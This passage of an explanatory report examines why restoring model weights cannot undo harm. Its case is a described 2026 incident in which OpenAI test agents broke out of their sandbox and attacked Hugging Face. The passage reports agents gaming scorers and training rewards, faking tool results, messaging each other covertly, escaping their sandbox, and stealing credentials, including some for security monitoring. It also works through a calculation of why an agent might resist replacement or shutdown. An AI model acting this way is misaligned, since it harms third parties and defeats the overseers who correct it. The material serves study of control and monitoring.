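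A developer can also run last year's saved weights in this year's harness. If the old model solved 30 per cent of a set of security problems when it was released and now solves 45 per cent with new tools and the same budget, the tools account for the extra 15 percentage points. The original test result is then out of date, even though the model hasn't changed.

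## What restoring the weights cannot undo

Restoring a checkpoint replaces a file on the developer's own computers. It doesn't undo anything the model has already done elsewhere, and the older file may have the same fault. Both problems arose in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a widely used host for open-weight models and datasets.

### What the agents did

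OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The most detailed account of the agents' behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For this report, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

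Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages as folder names in an internal store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the store. They shared discoveries and login credentials, and assigned each other work. One agent passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and more computing budget left.

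The agents also reached the internet through the package store. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not help them.

None of this required any weights to change. The agents learned of each other's discoveries through text, and agents that started later could join in soon after finding the board.

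### What happened to the weights

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model. According to the technical report, OpenAI had shut down all work with that family of models and locked down the weights by 23 July. Two days later, it stopped all training and inference with the research model and its derivatives. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

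OpenAI therefore kept the weights but cut off access to them. METR's investigators could not run the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The precaution was sensible, but it ruled out the repeated, controlled tests that saved weights make possible. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

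The reports do not establish whether any weights left OpenAI's systems. OpenAI lists data, code and credentials that the agents took, but not weights, though it doesn't rule out that weights were stolen. METR had agreed not to assess the extent of the security compromise. The question is reasonable because the agents eventually gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

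OpenAI also doesn't say whether any weights changed during the evaluations. They probably did not, since an evaluation is normally just inference.

### Effects outside the model

Locking down the research model did not recover anything its agents had taken. They had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and change its credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of private data that has been on a public page.

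According to The Record, Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that whenever the agents sent destructive commands to Hugging Face's cloud systems, they ran them only as simulations. If the agents had actually deleted data, Hugging Face would have needed its own backups to recover it, because restoring an earlier version of OpenAI's model would not have brought the data back.

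Other models could also use material the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and code from the earlier activity, and used them to create a new administrator credential at OpenAI. If a company replaces a misbehaving model without removing such material, the new model may have the same access.

METR describes a smaller version of the problem. Technical faults sometimes reset an agent's container, which returned the agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. Some agents seem to have started backing up their notes there in case of a reset.

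Restricted permissions are the best protection against effects outside the model, because they can prevent actions that nobody could reverse later. OpenAI has removed the package store from these environments and barred high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly. Permissions can still fail. These agents got past several barriers by finding unknown flaws, so OpenAI recommends using several independent barriers so that one flaw doesn't let an agent past all of them.

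Safer instructions also help. In a test after the incident, OpenAI's normal ChatGPT instructions and harness reduced the models' tendency to break into outside systems, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. That is a large effect for a change that leaves the weights alone, but it's less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent's discovery had been enough to draw in hundreds of others.

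### Faults that earlier checkpoints share

Going back one version fixed GPT-4o's flattery, but it's unclear how far back a developer would have to go with the research model. OpenAI found that agents first wrote a file to the package store on 20 April, 82 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The first message asking other agents for help followed on 12 May, during a training run.

Training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely.

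OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. An earlier checkpoint from that run might therefore be less dangerous but still have the fault. These rates come from training records, not from tests of the saved checkpoints, so they can't show which checkpoint would have been safe.

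A clean checkpoint can develop the fault again if training resumes with the same rewards. Suppose a task is impossible, and the model gets a reward of 0 for giving up and 1 for cheating successfully. If cheating works one time in 20, its average reward is 0.05, so training favors it over giving up. If correctly reporting that the task was impossible earned 0.3, training would favor the report unless cheating worked more than 30 per cent of the time.

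OpenAI is expanding the use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. But developers don't always know which tasks are broken. An agent that tried to break into the package store on 8 May had a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. If a grader wrongly treats a difficult task as impossible, the model will learn to give up on work it could have done.

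Monitoring during training addresses this problem better than a rollback does. It can show when a behavior began and which tasks rewarded it, so developers know what to fix before they resume training. They should also test the saved checkpoints for that behavior instead of assuming an older one is safe.

### Late detection

A rollback can't begin until someone recognizes the problem. OpenAI had several chances to do so before the attack on Hugging Face:

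| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the message board and the ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package store | It rebuilt the store and resumed security tests on 7 July |
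| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity involving package-store accounts | It began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

By then, Hugging Face had already cut off the agents (on 13 July) and announced the break-in (on 16 July). The delay was due more to how people responded to alerts than to a lack of them. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

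Rebuilding the package store on 6 July also deleted the message board. Agents created a new one within two days, because clearing the old messages had not changed the models' tendency to communicate this way.

Agents also act quickly. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions over three days, an average of about four a minute, though most failed. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At four actions a minute, agents could take about 240 actions in that hour. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

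**Monitoring with the authority to stop a run** is therefore more useful than monitoring alone. OpenAI says its current system, which checks the reasoning that models write as they work, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI was judging the system against an incident it already understood, which is easier than catching a new kind of misbehavior.

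**Independent logs** matter because an agent may try to alter the record of its actions. METR found faked tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found the faked results in transcripts that OpenAI gave it, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

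A developer can't easily alter records at another company. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen credentials among its agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response to an attack. This helped show that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

### Copies that the developer can't recall

A developer can restore or shut down only the copies it controls. Once it releases open weights, anyone who has downloaded them can alter that version or keep running it after the developer publishes a safer one. The security vendor ThreatDown counted 75 new models without guardrails on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the highest monthly figure. The count suggests that altered models have become common, though it doesn't show how many people used them or whether they did any harm. Restoring the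 developer's own original weights has no effect on these altered models.

The same goes for a stolen copy, even an encrypted one if the thief also has the key. Changing the keys afterward protects the files the developer still holds, but the old key still opens any copy taken earlier.

Developers can also lose track of their own copies. OpenAI had reported that the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint from that family and shut it down.

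Developers have to **control copies** before an emergency. For private weights, they need to keep a complete list of copies and limit who can read them. For open weights, the main safeguard is testing before release, including tests of what the model does after someone removes its refusals. On 23 July, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have technical means of throttling their systems. Developers can't use such a switch to throttle a copy on someone else's computer.

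Defenders can benefit from model copies that the developer is unable to recall. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked some of the material. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers, where no outside company could block or withdraw it.

### A system with a reason to resist correction

A rollback also requires that the system doesn't interfere with it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, for example by shutting it down or changing its goals. They worry that an agent that chooses whatever best achieves its current goal will usually expect to achieve less of it if someone changes that goal. The agent then has a reason to prevent the change, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive.

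Suppose an agent expects to score 100 on its goal if left alone and 20 if its developers replace it with an earlier version that has a different goal. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they will do so, and preventing them would cost 5 points:

- allow the change: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60
- prevent the change: 100 − 5 = 95

The agent does better by preventing the change when the chance of replacement is above 6.25 per cent. Fixed weights don't affect this calculation, which the agent can make and act on during ordinary inference. They may even preserve the goal that gives it a reason to resist.

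One possible solution is to give the agent 80 extra points if the developers replace it. Both outcomes are then worth 100 points, so the agent has no reason to spend 5 points preventing its replacement. But it also has no reason to keep the off switch working. If the switch broke and repairing it cost 1 point, the agent would leave it broken. It might also build other agents without an off switch. Soares and colleagues studied a more general version of this solution, along with others, and found that none had been shown to meet all their requirements.

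Current models don't necessarily pursue goals in this way, because their training doesn't guarantee that they have one stable goal or plans to protect it. A model may work towards whatever goal is in its prompt without trying to affect what happens after the session. In experiments using artificial scenarios, some models have resisted shutdown or replacement, while others have complied.

The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides. The agents pursued a goal for days and treated restrictions as obstacles. But some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help other agents, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers. Agreeing to the experiments doesn't refute Soares and colleagues, though, since an agent that cares only about a goal should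 accept its own end when that serves the goal.

Until developers can tell whether a system has such a goal, they can at least keep the means of correcting the system out of its reach. The tools for stopping it, restoring its weights and monitoring it should use separate accounts and machines. At OpenAI, the credentials that agents obtained on 19 July included some for the company's security monitoring tool.
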